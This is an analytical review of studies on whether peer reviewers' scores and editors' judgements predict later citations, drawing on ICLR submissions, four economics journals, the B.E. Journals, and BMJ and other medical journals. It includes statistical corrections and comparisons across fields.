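Huang and Zhou's correlations within each group are about twice as high, largely because of how they chose their papers. To cover the whole range of quality, they drew 30 papers from each score band from 2 to 8 and added every paper available in bands 1, 9 and 10, for a total of 232. Among all submissions to the conference, 61% had a mean score between 5 and 7. The standard deviation of the scores was 2.16 in the sample but only 1.16 across all submissions. Spreading the scores out, the reverse of range restriction, raises the correlation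 even though the reviewers are no better at predicting citations.

The formula for range restriction gives a rough idea of what an ordinary set of submissions would have shown. Here u is 1.16/2.16, or 0.54, so

r′ = 0.57 × 0.54 / √(1 − 0.57² + 0.57² × 0.54²) = 0.35

With a correlation of 0.35, the higher-scored of two papers has more citations about 61% of the time. If the sampling widened the spread by the same proportion within each group, correcting for it lowers the correlations for accepted and rejected papers to between 0.23 and 0.25. That is close to what Tran and colleagues found, so the two studies disagree much less than they appear to in the table.

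Huang and Zhou's samples are also small. The 95% range is about 0.22 to 0.60 for the 74 accepted papers and 0.08 to 0.66 for the 34 rejected ones. Huang and Zhou found citation records for 163 of the original 232 papers and could date the citations of 135. They kept the 126 that had at least one citation and a full set of model scores, including 18 that were withdrawn. Leaving out uncited papers removes many weak submissions, which may be why the converted figure of 0.35 is lower than the 0.46 for all papers at ICLR 2020.

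Tran and colleagues studied very young papers. They published their study in the year of the conference, when papers with a male last author had 4.73 citations on average and papers with a female last author had 4.16. Dividing by the number of days online adjusts for age, but such small counts are still noisy. They also found correlations of about zero among the papers ICLR had picked for a talk or a spotlight. With only 48 talks and 107 spotlights, the margins of error are about ±0.29 for talks and ±0.19 for spotlights, so these results don't show whether reviewers can rank the very best papers.

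The correlation over all submissions fell from 0.58 for ICLR 2017 to 0.47 for 2020, which Tran and colleagues take as one sign that reviewing had worsened. But the 2017 papers had three more years to collect citations, and ICLR introduced its four-value scale in 2020. Either difference would lower the later correlation.

Incomplete citation data can make a correlation look much weaker than it is. Human scores correlated with citations at 0.19 in the patchy records Huang and Zhou first collected, and at 0.56 in their fuller data for the same twelve months. Low correlations in studies that count citations soon after publication may therefore reflect incomplete data.

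Some of the remaining weakness comes from noise in the scores. For the 8,655 submissions to ICLR 2025 that authors did not withdraw, Huang and Zhou estimate the reliability of a single review at 0.33 and that of a paper's mean score, from about four reviewers, at 0.66. Dividing the observed correlation of 0.35 by the square root of 0.66 gives a correlation of 0.43 between citations and a score without noise. If discussion has inflated the agreement between reviewers, the true correlation is a little higher. Using the reliability of 0.59 from separate committees at NeurIPS 2021, it would be 0.46, which would make reviewers' shared opinion a moderately good guide to citations.

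Exceptionally high scores may predict citations better than other scores do. The ten papers with the highest scores in Huang and Zhou's sample included 5 of the 13 most cited, when chance would give one. Such scores are extremely rare, with only 15 submissions to ICLR 2025 in the 9 and 10 bands. Five papers are too few for a firm conclusion, but the result contrasts with the near-zero correlation that Cortes and Lawrence found among accepted papers.

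*Are reviewer scores consistent with citations?* (Xie, Jia and colleagues, 2024) compared ICLR talks, posters and rejected papers, weighting scores by reviewers' stated confidence. The three groups differed in both scores and citations. Scores and citations correlated positively, but not closely enough to use one as a substitute for the other.

They also found that reviewers of rejected papers were more confident than reviewers of accepted ones. Wang, Peng and colleagues had earlier found a similar pattern at ICLR from 2017 to 2019, where the most confident reviewers gave an average score of 4.95 and the least confident gave 5.68. Among papers accepted to NeurIPS 2014, reviewers' confidence tracked citations better than their quality scores did. But ICLR reviewers are often confident because they have found a flaw, so a conference could not simply favour papers with confident reviewers.

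### Choosing among rejected papers

Papers that ICLR narrowly rejects tend to be cited more than those it clearly rejects. *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Fan Huang, 2026) compares 441 rejected or withdrawn papers that scored within half a point of their year's median accepted paper with 6,726 that scored lower. The median paper had 9 citations in the higher-scoring group and 5 in the other. The two groups include only 29% of rejected and withdrawn submissions, because the search for later versions missed the rest, but the difference is in the direction the correlations suggest.

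Wang also asks how an organisation that could rescue a few of its rejected proposals should choose them. One answer is a "golden ticket", which lets a single reviewer push through a proposal that the rest of the panel would turn down. Villum Fonden, a Danish foundation, has given its reviewers such a vote since 2017, and the US National Science Foundation has proposed trials in its budget request for 2027. The argument for golden tickets is that averaging reviewers' scores favours proposals nobody objects to over those a single reviewer loves.

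ICLR has no golden tickets, but it rejects many papers that one reviewer liked. Of the 10,625 rejected papers in Wang's study, 62% had at least one score that would have given the paper an even chance of acceptance if it had been the mean. For each year, Wang ranked the rejected papers by four rules:

- **Panel mean**: the average of the reviewers' scores.
- **Highest score**: the most favourable single review.
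- **Disagreement**: the variance of the scores, whichever direction the odd one out lies in.
- **Lone supporter**: the gap between the highest and second-highest scores, after adjusting for the panel mean and the number of reviewers.

Each rule then rescues its top-ranked papers. The number rescued each year is a fixed share, from 1% to 10%, of the number ICLR accepted that year. At 10%, this comes to 686 papers over seven conferences, since the main analysis excludes 2020 for its unusual scoring scale. The outcome is the rescued papers' average citation percentile among all submissions from the same year. The table shows how many percentile points this average is above or below the result of a lottery among the rejected papers.

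| Rule | 1% | 2% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel mean | 10.7 | 8.3 | 7.0 | 6.6 |
| Highest score | 9.2 | 8.2 | 6.1 | 5.6 |
| Disagreement | 0.7 | 1.7 | 0.6 | 1.9 |
| Lone supporter | 3.8 | 1.5 | −2.5 | −1.1 |

The panel mean does best regardless of the number of places. Only the gains from the panel mean and the highest score are clearly different from zero.

A gain of 6.6 points is about a quarter of the standard deviation of citation percentiles among rejected papers. The papers with that gain probably had scores 1.4 to 2 standard deviations above the average for rejected papers, depending on the shape of the distribution. The gain would then imply a correlation of about 0.13 to 0.18 between scores and citation percentiles, slightly below the 0.22 from ICLR 2020.

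Ranking papers by their highest review score helps identify influential ones, but apparently only because one reviewer's high score also raises the mean. The highest score's advantage disappeared once Wang adjusted it for the panel mean and the number of reviewers.

A second test compared pairs of rejected papers with the same year, number of reviewers and mean score. In each pair, only one paper had a score at or above the estimated acceptance threshold. For example, a paper with scores of 3, 3 and 8 might be paired with one that got 4, 5 and 5. Across the 698 pairs with citation data for both papers, the papers with such a score were 0.17 percentile points higher in citations, with a margin of error of nearly 3 points either way. This is what one would expect if a score far from the others mostly reflects that reviewer's taste.

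This is decent evidence against rescuing papers because of one high score, but weaker evidence against golden tickets. A reviewer with only one ticket would presumably choose carefully, and might know something the score does not capture. ICLR's scores also date from after the discussion, so a reviewer who was enthusiastic at first may have been persuaded to lower their score.

The outcome measure, an average percentile, is a bigger limitation. Funders want golden tickets to find rare breakthroughs, but finding a few would barely change the average. Replacing five papers at the 50th percentile with five at the 99th would raise the average for 686 papers by less than 0.4 points. Wang acknowledges that we can conclude little about such cases from the results.

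### Papers without a citation record

Most of the 30% of rejected papers without a citation record are from recent years. Wang has records for at least 96% of the rejected papers from 2017, 2018, 2019 and 2021, but only 55% to 61% of those from 2022 to 2024. Wang searched by hand for 150 of the unmatched papers and found later versions of 8, possible matches that Wang could not confirm for 107, and nothing for the other 35. So not all of the missing papers were abandoned.

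The panel mean's advantage probably does not depend on the missing papers. Wang recalculated the gains with 10% of places, assuming in turn that these papers had the lowest possible percentile, the average for rejected papers, or the percentile of an uncited paper. The panel mean's gain ranged from 5.1 to 9.9 points, and the lone supporter's from −1.5 to −0.7. The panel mean also did better in the years with fuller records, beating the lottery by about 10.8 points for conferences up to 2022, where 86% of rejected papers have a record.

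The finding about lone supporters is less secure. Records are missing for 231 of the 686 papers that the rule picked. Without assumptions about those papers, the rule's true gain could be anywhere from −31 to +30 points. Such extremes are unlikely, but these data cannot rule out the possibility that lone supporters spot papers that later become hard to trace.

### Does disagreement signal impact?

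Many researchers suspect that a paper which divides its reviewers is more likely to matter than one they all find acceptable. Xie and colleagues found some support for this at ICLR, where papers with more inconsistent reviews tended to have more citations. Wang reports that the association also appears among rejected papers alone.

In Wang's own test, disagreement was at best a weak signal. With 10% of places, ranking by variance beat the lottery by 1.9 points, with a 95% range of −0.3 to 4.3. The gain was clearer for conferences up to 2023, at 3.8 points, but the 2024 papers lowered it. Results for single years ranged from −3.1 points in 2024 to 6.7 in 2021. In the main sample, ranking by variance did 4.7 points worse than ranking by the panel mean.

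Disagreement may predict citations partly because it rules out the worst papers. If every reviewer gives a paper a 2 or a 3, its mean and variance are both low, whereas a rejected paper with widely spread scores must have had at least one fairly good review. Ranking by variance would avoid many very weak papers without being especially good at finding strong ones. The variance rule and the panel mean picked only 67 of the same papers out of 686, when chance would produce about 45, which fits this explanation.

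Disagreement among reviewers is also unlikely to be a reliable sign of originality. Wang cites a study of 49 journals in which reviewers disagreed about as much over conventional papers as over novel ones. ICLR's area chairs don't seem to penalise disagreement much either. Feilian Huang estimates that, among papers with the same mean score, an extra point of standard deviation lowers the chance of acceptance about as much as a 0.04-point drop in the mean would. An organisation that wanted more influential papers would gain more by accepting the next-highest-scoring papers than by seeking out controversial ones.

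### Scores and disruption

Citation counts do not distinguish a paper that changed a field's direction from one that is widely cited for a handy tool. Fan Huang therefore compared review scores with a measure of disruption, which is meant to identify papers that led later researchers away from earlier work. Among 8,586 accepted papers, disruption had almost no correlation with the mean review score (−0.003) or the variance of the scores (−0.005). Accepted and rejected papers had almost the same average disruption, and 10.3% of rejected papers were in the top tenth for disruption, compared with 9.5% of accepted ones.

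The measure, which Kim and colleagues developed, starts from a network of citations among ICLR papers. A program takes many random walks through the network, moving from paper to paper along the citations. From these walks it learns two lists of 100 numbers for each paper. The past vector, p, places the paper near the work it builds on, and the future vector, f, places it near the work that followed. Disruption is one minus the cosine similarity of the two vectors:

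Δ = 1 − (f · p) / (|f| |p|)

Δ is low when later papers stay close to the sources a paper drew on, and high when they move away from those sources. A low Δ means the vectors point in similar directions. The average Δ at ICLR is 0.76.

Disruption in this sense is somewhat related to influence. Fan Huang took the 739 papers that other ICLR papers cited most, roughly the top 2%, and found that one of them ranks above a randomly chosen other paper on disruption 83% of the time. But this is not an independent check, because the disruption measure and the citation counts come from the same network. Across the 22,302 papers with a disruption value, the correlation between disruption and citations per year was 0.30. The network also leaves out citations from outside ICLR, so it misses a paper's influence on other fields, such as biology, and on work at other conferences.

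The measure ranks some influential papers very low. *Score-Based Generative Modeling through SDEs*, which won an Outstanding Paper award in 2021 and became central to work on image generation, is at the 26th percentile. *Analytic-DPM*, which won the same award in 2022, is at the 8th. Both extended existing lines of research, and the researchers who built on them kept working in the same area. A paper can be highly influential because it makes an existing approach succeed, but this lowers its rank on the measure.

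A more serious problem is that a paper's rank depends heavily on how the program runs. When Fan Huang repeated the calculation with fewer walks and in a different order, the new ranks correlated slightly negatively with the original ones, between −0.18 and −0.10. Runs that differed only in their random starting point correlated better, at about 0.55.

Under the attenuation formula, a true correlation of 0.30 with review scores would still appear as 0.22 if the measure's reliability is 0.55, and that would be clearly detectable in a sample of this size. But if the near-zero agreement between the two versions is a better guide to reliability, the measure contains very little information about individual papers, and its correlation with scores would be close to zero even if reviewers were good at recognising disruptive work.

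Fan Huang also concludes that reviewers overrate fashionable topics and underrate niche ones. For example, papers on text-to-video generation rank much higher on review scores than on disruption, while the reverse is true of papers on quantum machine learning. Averages over a topic are less noisy than ranks for single papers, so this conclusion may be partly right. But in a crowded field, where each group builds on the last group's methods, even important papers will tend to have low disruption values, and reviewers may be right to score them highly.

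## Four economics journals: referees' recommendations and later citations

Card and DellaVigna (2017), in *What Do Editors Maximize?*, tested how well the recommendations of referees (reviewers) predict citations, and whether editors choose the papers that will be cited most. They used confidential records from four leading economics journals: the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, the *Review of Economic Studies*, the *Review of Economics and Statistics* and the *Journal of the European Economic Association*.

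### Submissions and citation counts

The records cover 29,868 submissions from 2003 to 2013. Editors rejected 42% without consulting referees, with rates ranging from 20% at the *Review of Economic Studies* to 60% at the *Quarterly Journal*. They gave 8% of submissions a revise-and-resubmit (R&R) decision, which usually leads to publication. The main analysis covers the 15,177 papers that editors sent to at least two referees. Each referee chose one of seven recommendations, from "definitely reject" through three grades of R&R to "accept". About two thirds of the recommendations were to reject or definitely reject.

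A program running on the journals' own computers searched Google Scholar for each paper's title. It kept entries that shared at least one author's surname with the paper, added up their citations, and removed all names and titles from the output. Google Scholar also lists unpublished papers, so a rejected paper could have citations even if it was never published. Papers with no match counted as uncited. Some of these must have been retitled, but dropping all the unmatched papers did not change the main results. The counts date from 2015, less than two years after the newest papers were submitted.

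Card and DellaVigna compare papers submitted to the same journal in the same year. They transform the citation counts with asinh(c) = ln(c + √(1 + c²)), which closely follows the logarithm but is defined at zero. They state differences in log points, or hundredths of a natural logarithm. A gap of 10 log points means about 10% more citations, and a gap of 100 means 2.7 times as many.

Among papers with two referees, citations rise steeply with the recommendations. The last column converts each average back into a number of citations.

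| The two recommendations | Average asinh(citations) | Equivalent citations |
|---|---|---|
| Both definitely reject | 1.4 | 2 |
| Both reject | 2.5 | 6 |
| One reject, one strong R&R | 3.2 | 12 |
| Both R&R | 3.8 | 22 |
| Both strong R&R | 4.1 | 30 |

Few papers get two strong recommendations, so these contrasts overstate how well referees predict citations overall. Card and DellaVigna do not report a correlation between recommendations and citations, but a rough one can be calculated from how often referees used each category, how many citations papers in each category received, and how closely referees agreed. For papers with two or three reports, the correlation is about 0.30 to 0.35, which means that in about 60% of pairs, the paper with better reports has more citations.

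Facts available before any referee has read a paper predict its citations about as well as the referees' recommendations do. The recommendations, together with differences between journals and years, explain 20% of the variation in log citations. The authors' publication record, the number of authors and the field, together with the same journal and year differences, also explain 20%. All of these combined explain 26%.

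### Separating foresight from the effect of publication

Referees' recommendations largely determine which papers the journals publish. Editors invited a revision for 0.3% of papers with two "reject" recommendations and 79% of papers with two "revise and resubmit" recommendations. Publication itself could therefore account for part of the link between recommendations and citations, as acceptance at a conference could.

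Card and DellaVigna first checked this with papers submitted in 2012 and 2013, few of which could have appeared in print by mid-2015. They compared papers that editors had invited for revision with rejected papers that had seemed equally likely to be invited. The invited papers had 30 log points more citations, compared with 60 to 80 in the full sample. Publication may therefore explain around half of the full-sample difference, although recent papers have also had less time for any difference in merit to show in their citations.

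Card, DellaVigna and colleagues (2019) describe a more direct correction in *Are Referees and Editors in Economics Gender Neutral?* Some editors invite more revisions than others, so similar papers can receive different decisions. If papers handled by lenient editors attract more citations than similar papers handled by strict ones, the difference must come from publication rather than merit. The method assumes that an editor affects citations only through the decision, which could be wrong if, for example, lenient editors also handle more popular topics within a field.

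The correction makes little difference to the link between referees' recommendations and citations. An R&R recommendation is associated with 189 log points more citations than "definitely reject" after the correction, and 196 in the earlier study's similar model without it. Publication therefore cannot explain most of the link at these journals.

### What a citation-maximising editor would do

To judge the editors' choices, Card and DellaVigna compare them with those of an imaginary editor who wants to publish the best papers possible. Quality, q, is not directly observable, but the editor can estimate it from three sources:

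log q = β₀ + β₁x + β₂R + φ

Here x stands for facts about the paper, such as its field and its authors' publication record, R for the referees' recommendations, and φ for everything else that makes the paper better or worse than x and R suggest. The editor reads the paper and gets a noisy impression of φ. A sensible editor discounts this impression more the noisier it is, which gives v, a best guess of φ. The editor then invites a revision if the expected quality, β₀ + β₁x + β₂R + v, is above a threshold.

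Two assumptions turn this into a prediction about data. The threshold must be the same for every author, and citations must be proportional to quality, also at the same rate for every author. Under these conditions, the editor should weigh each piece of information in proportion to how well it predicts citations:

weight in the decision = effect on log citations / σ

where σ is the standard deviation of v. The model does not assume that referees are fair. If they are too harsh on some group of authors, papers by that group will receive more citations than their reports predict, and the editor should raise their chances to compensate.

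The next table compares the editors' actual weights with the model's expected weights. The weights come from a statistical model of the decision, and the expected weights are scaled so that the two match exactly in the R&R row.

| | Effect on log citations | Expected weight | Actual weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak R&R rather than definitely reject | 1.50 | 3.5 | 3.16 |
| R&R rather than definitely reject | 1.96 | 4.6 | 4.62 |
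| Strong R&R rather than definitely reject | 2.34 | 5.5 | 5.56 |
| Eight or more recent publications rather than none | 1.05 | 2.5 | 0.49 |
| Three authors rather than one | 0.31 | 0.7 | −0.02 |

Editors used referees' recommendations almost exactly as the model predicts, but gave authors' publication records only about a fifth of the expected weight. They ignored the number of authors, although papers with more authors receive more citations.

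In the published version of *What Do Editors Maximize?*, Card and DellaVigna (2020) report a second departure from the model. Editors give significantly more weight to recommendations from referees who have published a lot, even though these referees predict citations no better than others do.

### Much-published authors: a higher bar or too many citations?

Card and DellaVigna measure how well known a paper's authors are by counting the articles each published in 35 leading journals over the previous five years and using the highest count. Among papers with the same recommendations, those with a count of at least eight received nearly three times as many citations as those with a count of zero, a gap of 105 log points. Among papers that editors invited for revision, the gap was still 82 log points. In the published version of the study, a gap remains after allowing for the effect of publication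 on citations.

One explanation is that referees and editors hold well-known authors to a higher standard, perhaps to leave room for newcomers. The other is that these authors receive more citations than their papers deserve. They have more colleagues and former students who know their work, and researchers choosing among several similar papers may cite the one by the most famous author.

The citation data cannot separate a higher threshold for some authors from an excess of citations to their work. In the model, the two add up to a single gap between the expected and actual weights, and either could account for all of it.

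Card and DellaVigna (2016) therefore asked specialists to judge quality separately, in a survey whose plan they had registered in advance. They paired papers from the leading economics journals by year and field. One paper in each pair had an author with at least four recent publications, while the other's authors each had at most one. Of the 93 academics and doctoral students they approached, 74 replied, and each compared the papers in two pairs. Respondents rated the papers' rigour, importance, novelty and exposition. They also saw both papers' citation counts and stated how many citations one paper should have, given the other's count.

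On average, respondents would have cut the much-published authors' relative citations by 2% (standard error 5%). If over-citation explained the whole gap, the cut would have had to be about two thirds. Card and DellaVigna conclude that referees and editors favour less established authors.

The survey is weaker evidence for this conclusion than its small standard error suggests. Respondents saw the actual counts before suggesting better ones, and people asked to correct a number tend to stay close to it. They changed many of the counts, shrinking the differences between papers by about 30% on a log scale, but they did so in both directions. Specialists probably also recognised many of the papers, and if the whole profession overrates famous authors, they may too.

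The ratings of rigour, importance, novelty and exposition should be less vulnerable to anchoring, and they showed no sign that papers by prolific authors were worse than equally cited papers by others. But the ratings were only weakly related to citations, so they might have differed very little even if prolific authors' papers were substantially over-cited.

Some evidence of a higher bar comes from an experiment at the *American Economic Review*, cited by Card and DellaVigna, in which Rebecca Blank randomly hid authors' names from some referees. Hiding the names appeared to raise the acceptance rate for authors from the top five universities by 20 percentage points, though the estimate is very imprecise. Favouritism towards the elite would have had the opposite effect. Much-published referees at the four journals also did not go easier on much-published authors. A higher bar probably explains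 part of the gap, but the evidence does not show how much.

### Using citations to test for a gender gap

Card and colleagues used the same approach to test whether referees hold women to a higher standard than men. If referees apply one standard, men's and women's papers with the same recommendations should later receive similar numbers of citations. If the women's papers receive more, the women presumably had to write better papers to get the same recommendations.

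Papers written only by women received 22 log points, or about 25%, more citations than papers written only by men with similar recommendations and characteristics. This is about the difference in citations between a paper with two weak R&R recommendations and one with a weak R&R and a full R&R. Male and female referees gave the same papers similar ratings, so if referees hold women's papers to a higher standard, both male and female referees do so.

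The test assumes that women's papers do not receive more citations than men's papers of equal quality. The 141 economists in a survey expected women's papers to receive about 6% fewer. If they are right, the true gap in standards would be larger than 25%. The survey only measures opinion, but it makes over-citation a less plausible explanation here than for famous authors.

It also assumes that women's papers do not attract extra citations for reasons that referees rightly ignore. Women in the sample wrote more empirical papers, for example, and papers with less formal theory tend to be cited more. Card and colleagues examined 1,719 of the published papers and found that controlling for such differences in content lowered the women's advantage from 12 to 9 log points. The standard error in this smaller sample was 13 log points, which is too large to tell how much of the advantage these differences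 explain.

The choice of controls affects the result more. With the same recommendations but no adjustment for other characteristics, women's papers received 7 log points fewer citations than men's. Women's papers show a citation advantage mainly after adjusting for publication records, because women had published less on average and authors with fewer publications receive fewer citations. But publication records are the result of past refereeing. If women need better papers to get published, a woman with two publications will on average be a stronger researcher than a man with two. Established authors' papers, whatever the author's gender, receive more citations than referees' recommendations predict. Part of the apparent gender gap could therefore be the same effect, if women's publication records understate how strong they are as researchers.

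Editors gave gender almost no weight, so they did not correct for how referees treated papers by women. In the 2019 draft, Card and colleagues estimate that citation-maximising editors would invite revisions of 18.5% of refereed papers written only by women, rather than 12.2%. For an average female economist, who writes most of her papers with at least one man, the rate would rise by only 1.6 percentage points. In the published version, Card, DellaVigna and colleagues estimate the shortfall at 1.7 percentage points for papers with female authors.

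### Four quality tiers at the B.E. Journals

The B.E. Journals, a group of economics journals from Berkeley Electronic Press, offered an unusual way to study editors' choices because they published articles in four quality tiers. A single round of refereeing determined both whether to publish an article and in which tier. Papers in lower tiers therefore reached the same readers as those in higher tiers, without the delay of submission to another journal.

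Hofmeister and Krapf (2011), in *How Do Editors Select Papers*, collected citations up to November 2010 for 572 articles published between 2001 and 2006. Articles in the top two tiers averaged 3.8 citations, those in the third tier 2.9 and those in the bottom tier 1.6. But readers could see the tiers and may have paid more attention to articles in the higher ones.

Hofmeister and Krapf then re-sorted the articles by citations, weighting each citation by the impact of the journal it came from and adjusting for the article's topic, journal and year. They combined the top two tiers and kept the number of articles in each tier the same. Only 33 of the 104 articles in the combined top tier (32%) would have stayed there, though that is 1.75 times as many as random sorting would produce. Their full table implies a correlation of about 0.23 between the editors' tiers and the citation-based ones.

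Authors' reputations produced a gap similar to the one at the four journals. Within the same tier, articles with an author from a top-ten institution received at least 90% more weighted citations than articles without prominent authors or institutions. Hofmeister and Krapf suggest that editors may want to promote newcomers, may overrate topics that interest them, or may judge quality more accurately than citations measure it.

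The study has no data on papers that the journals rejected outright, which made up more than half of submissions to the macroeconomics journal. If most of the rejected papers would have attracted few citations, the editors' overall judgement was better than the re-sorting suggests.

### Whether economics referees are better forecasters

Economics referees' apparent advantage over machine-learning reviewers in predicting citations mostly disappears when the comparison includes rejected papers. It looks large when one compares the steep rise in citations with better recommendations at the four journals to the near-zero correlation between review scores and citations among papers accepted at NeurIPS 2014.

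| Papers | Correlation with citations |
|---|---|
| Four economics journals, all refereed papers | About 0.30 to 0.35 |
| ICLR 2020, all submissions | 0.46 |
| ICLR 2025, all submissions, adjusted for sampling | 0.35 |
| B.E. Journals, published papers, by tier | 0.23 |
| NeurIPS 2014, accepted papers | 0.05 |

The comparison is still rough. Economics editors reject many weak papers before refereeing, so referees have the harder task of judging papers that differ less in quality. But most of the economics papers had more time to collect citations than the ICLR papers.

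Among papers that survive selection, the link between reviewers' judgements and later citations seems clearer in economics. At the four journals, invited papers with the strongest recommendations and author records received about 50 log points more citations than invited papers that had looked marginal. Together with the B.E. Journals' 0.23, this suggests that economists can distinguish good papers from very good ones to some extent.

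Editors may deserve some of the credit, since they choose the referees and use their own judgement. Among papers with similar authors and fields, those that editors sent to referees later received about 75 log points more citations than those they rejected without review. Even the papers rejected after review received 60 log points more, and publication in these journals cannot explain that difference. But editors' skill in screening papers does not make the referees' recommendations more accurate.

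There is less reason to credit longer or more careful reviews. The rank correlation between two economics referees of the same paper is about 0.25, almost the same as the 0.24 between two ICLR reviewers in 2023. More time does not seem to help much either. In *Understanding Expert Choices Using Decision Time*, Card, DellaVigna and colleagues (2024) estimate that the four journals could eliminate all delays longer than the current median with almost no loss in decision quality. But the median economics paper already gets much longer than the few weeks of a conference review, so this does not show that conference reviewing would do as well.

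Economists often circulate working papers long before publication, which could shift the comparison in either direction. A rejected paper can find readers without a journal, so its citations depend less on the referees' verdict. But an author's reputation also attracts readers to a working paper, and at these journals reputation predicts many citations that the referees' recommendations do not.

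## Medical and ecology journals: editors' citation forecasts and the fate of rejected manuscripts

*The BMJ*, a general medical journal, asked its editors to forecast how often papers would be cited, whereas economics referees recommend whether a journal should publish a paper.

### Ten editors and 505 papers

Schroter, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of editors' abilities to predict the citation potential of research manuscripts*, studied 534 peer-reviewed manuscripts due for discussion at an editorial meeting between August 2015 and December 2016. The editors attending each meeting, ten in all, independently rated how many citations they expected each manuscript to receive in the year of publication and the following year: none, fewer than 10, 10 to 17 (about average for a *BMJ* paper), or more than 17.

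By the end of 2019, 505 of the manuscripts had appeared as full articles, 219 of them in *The BMJ* and the rest in other journals. The median paper received 9 citations; 55% received fewer than 10, 21% received 10 to 17, and 24% received more than 17.

Individual editors picked the right citation band for between 31% and 52% of the manuscripts, and only one of the ten was right more than half the time. Someone who put every manuscript in the "fewer than 10" band would have been right about half the time. All ten editors tended to give higher ratings to papers that were later cited more, but citation counts varied widely among papers with the same rating. Editors gave low ratings to papers that became highly cited more often than they gave high ratings to papers that were later cited little.

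Schroter and colleagues also report κ (kappa), which measures how far agreement exceeds chance. It is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and the editors' values ran from 0.01 to 0.19. κ is on a different scale from the correlations in other studies, so these low values can't be compared with them directly. The table shows what an editor would achieve if forecasts and citations both followed a bell curve and the editor used the bands in the right proportions, with the two lowest bands merged.

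| Correlation between forecasts and citations | Right band | κ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 0 |
| 0.2 | 46% | 0.09 |
| 0.3 | 49% | 0.14 |
| 0.4 | 52% | 0.19 |

If κ gives no credit for near misses, the best *BMJ* editors' forecasts were therefore about as accurate as a correlation of 0.4 would imply, and the worst were barely better than chance. Economics referees' recommendations, with correlations of 0.30 to 0.35, fall within this range. Experts do not seem to have predicted citations much better when asked for a forecast rather than a judgement of quality.

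The editors also had to forecast without knowing which journal would publish the paper. Papers that *The BMJ* accepted had a median of 12 citations, compared with 7 for those it rejected. Some of that gap probably comes from the journal's large readership, as with the identical papers that Larivière and Gingras found in two journals. An editor who judged a paper correctly could still predict the wrong citation band because colleagues rejected it. The counting window added noise too, since a paper published in January had almost a year longer to collect citations than one published in December. *Evaluation of Editors' Abilities to Estimate Citation Potential of Research Manuscripts*, an earlier conference abstract of the study, reports similar results for the first two full years after publication, so the difference in counting time seems to have mattered little.

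### Whether averaging the editors would help

Schroter and colleagues conclude that "there is no wisdom of the crowd when it comes to BMJ editors". On average, 43% of the editors who rated a manuscript chose the right citation band, and at least half did so for 160 manuscripts (32%).

The 43% is the accuracy of a typical individual editor, and the 32% depends on half the editors agreeing on one of four bands. Neither figure measures the accuracy of the editors' average forecast, which can be informative even when they don't agree on a band, as often happens. If three editors choose "fewer than 10", "10 to 17" and "more than 17", no band has a majority, but their average would still rank the paper above one that all three placed in the lowest band.

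A proper test would compare how well the editors' mean rating and a single editor's rating correlate with citations. Averaging should help if the editors' errors are partly independent. Suppose each editor's forecasts have a correlation of 0.2 with citations and 0.3 with any other editor's forecasts. The mean of five editors' forecasts would then have a correlation of 0.30 with citations, which is a real improvement but still far from reliable. Averaging would not help if the editors all made the same errors, and the published figures don't show whether they did.

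### Davis's objections

Phil Davis, a publishing consultant, argued in The Scholarly Kitchen, a blog about academic publishing, that the editors had done much better than the study suggests. *The BMJ* receives about 4,000 research manuscripts a year. Its editors reject more than 80% without review and another 7% to 9% after review. The editorial committee then rejects a further 6%, which leaves 4% for publication. Davis thinks the papers that get this far may differ little from one another.

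The editors were rating roughly the top tenth of submissions, as judged by the journal, and this range restriction lowers the accuracy one should expect. But the papers still varied widely in citations, from 0 to 150, with the middle half between 4 and 17, even if the manuscripts offered few clues to these differences.

Davis also rightly calls the study's 50% threshold for a good forecaster arbitrary. Accuracy depends on the number of bands and how many papers fall into each, so 50% would be excellent with ten equal bands but no better than chance with two. He says the editors could generally tell which papers would fall into the low, average and high groups. This is fair for the better forecasters but overstates the ability of an editor with a κ of 0.01.

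Davis's remaining objection is that citation potential plays no part in *The BMJ*'s decisions. That matters for judging how well the editors do their jobs, but it does not explain why they forecast badly when asked, except perhaps by suggesting that they had little practice. Davis and the study differ mainly in tone. The study appeared in the journal's Christmas issue, which is traditionally humorous, and Schroter told Davis that the team had tried to make the paper entertaining "by mocking the editors".

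Davis suggests that a journal seeking citations might do better with software. Statistical models could already forecast citations fairly well in 2008, when Lokker, McKibbon and colleagues published one in *The BMJ* that used information available within three weeks of a clinical paper's publication. In a set of papers held back for testing, it explained 56% of the variation in citations after two years, equivalent to a correlation of 0.75. But the model used information that the editors could not have had, such as how many databases indexed the paper and whether digests for doctors had picked it up. Much of its advantage may come from this information about where and how widely a paper had circulated.

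### The most cited papers that three medical journals turned away

The manuscripts in the *BMJ* study had all passed the editors' initial screening. Kyle Siler, Kirby Lee and Lisa Bero also studied that stage, following 1,008 manuscripts submitted in 2003 and 2004 to *The BMJ*, *The Lancet* and *Annals of Internal Medicine*. The journals rejected 946 of them, and 757 of those later appeared elsewhere, according to *Peer review could reject breakthrough manuscripts, study shows* (2014), a Phys.org report that reprints the study's abstract.

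The journals' judgements generally matched later citations. Rejected papers received fewer citations than accepted ones, and within both groups, papers with lower reviewer scores received fewer than those with higher scores. Papers that editors rejected without review also received fewer citations than papers rejected after review. Publication in the rejecting journal can't explain this last difference, since none of these papers appeared there, although reviewers' comments may have helped some of the papers that were reviewed.

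Yet the journals had rejected all 14 of the most cited papers, including 12 that editors never sent to reviewers.

The three journals accepted only 62 manuscripts, about 8% of those eventually published. If they had chosen by lottery, they would have missed all 14 of the top papers about one time in three, so the result is no evidence that editors are biased against exceptional work. It is evidence against a strong ability to recognise such work, because if the top papers had been three times as likely as others to be accepted, the journals would have missed all 14 only about 3% of the time. Publication in a leading journal also attracts citations, so one would expect a few accepted papers near the top even if editors had no foresight.

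The figure of 12 out of 14 is also only slightly higher than expected by chance. Editors had rejected roughly three quarters of all the manuscripts without review at one or more of the journals, so a random group of 14 would be expected to include 10 or 11 such papers.

Siler and colleagues suggest that strategies that raise the average quality of published research may also increase the risk of rejecting unconventional or outstanding work, according to *Peer review effectiveness* (2016), a summary by the European Association of Science Editors. A journal with very few places can reject every paper with a visible weakness and still fill its pages with good ones. This is a plausible reason why selective journals might miss exceptional papers, but citation counts alone cannot show that the 14 papers were unconventional, because they may have been ordinary studies on popular subjects.

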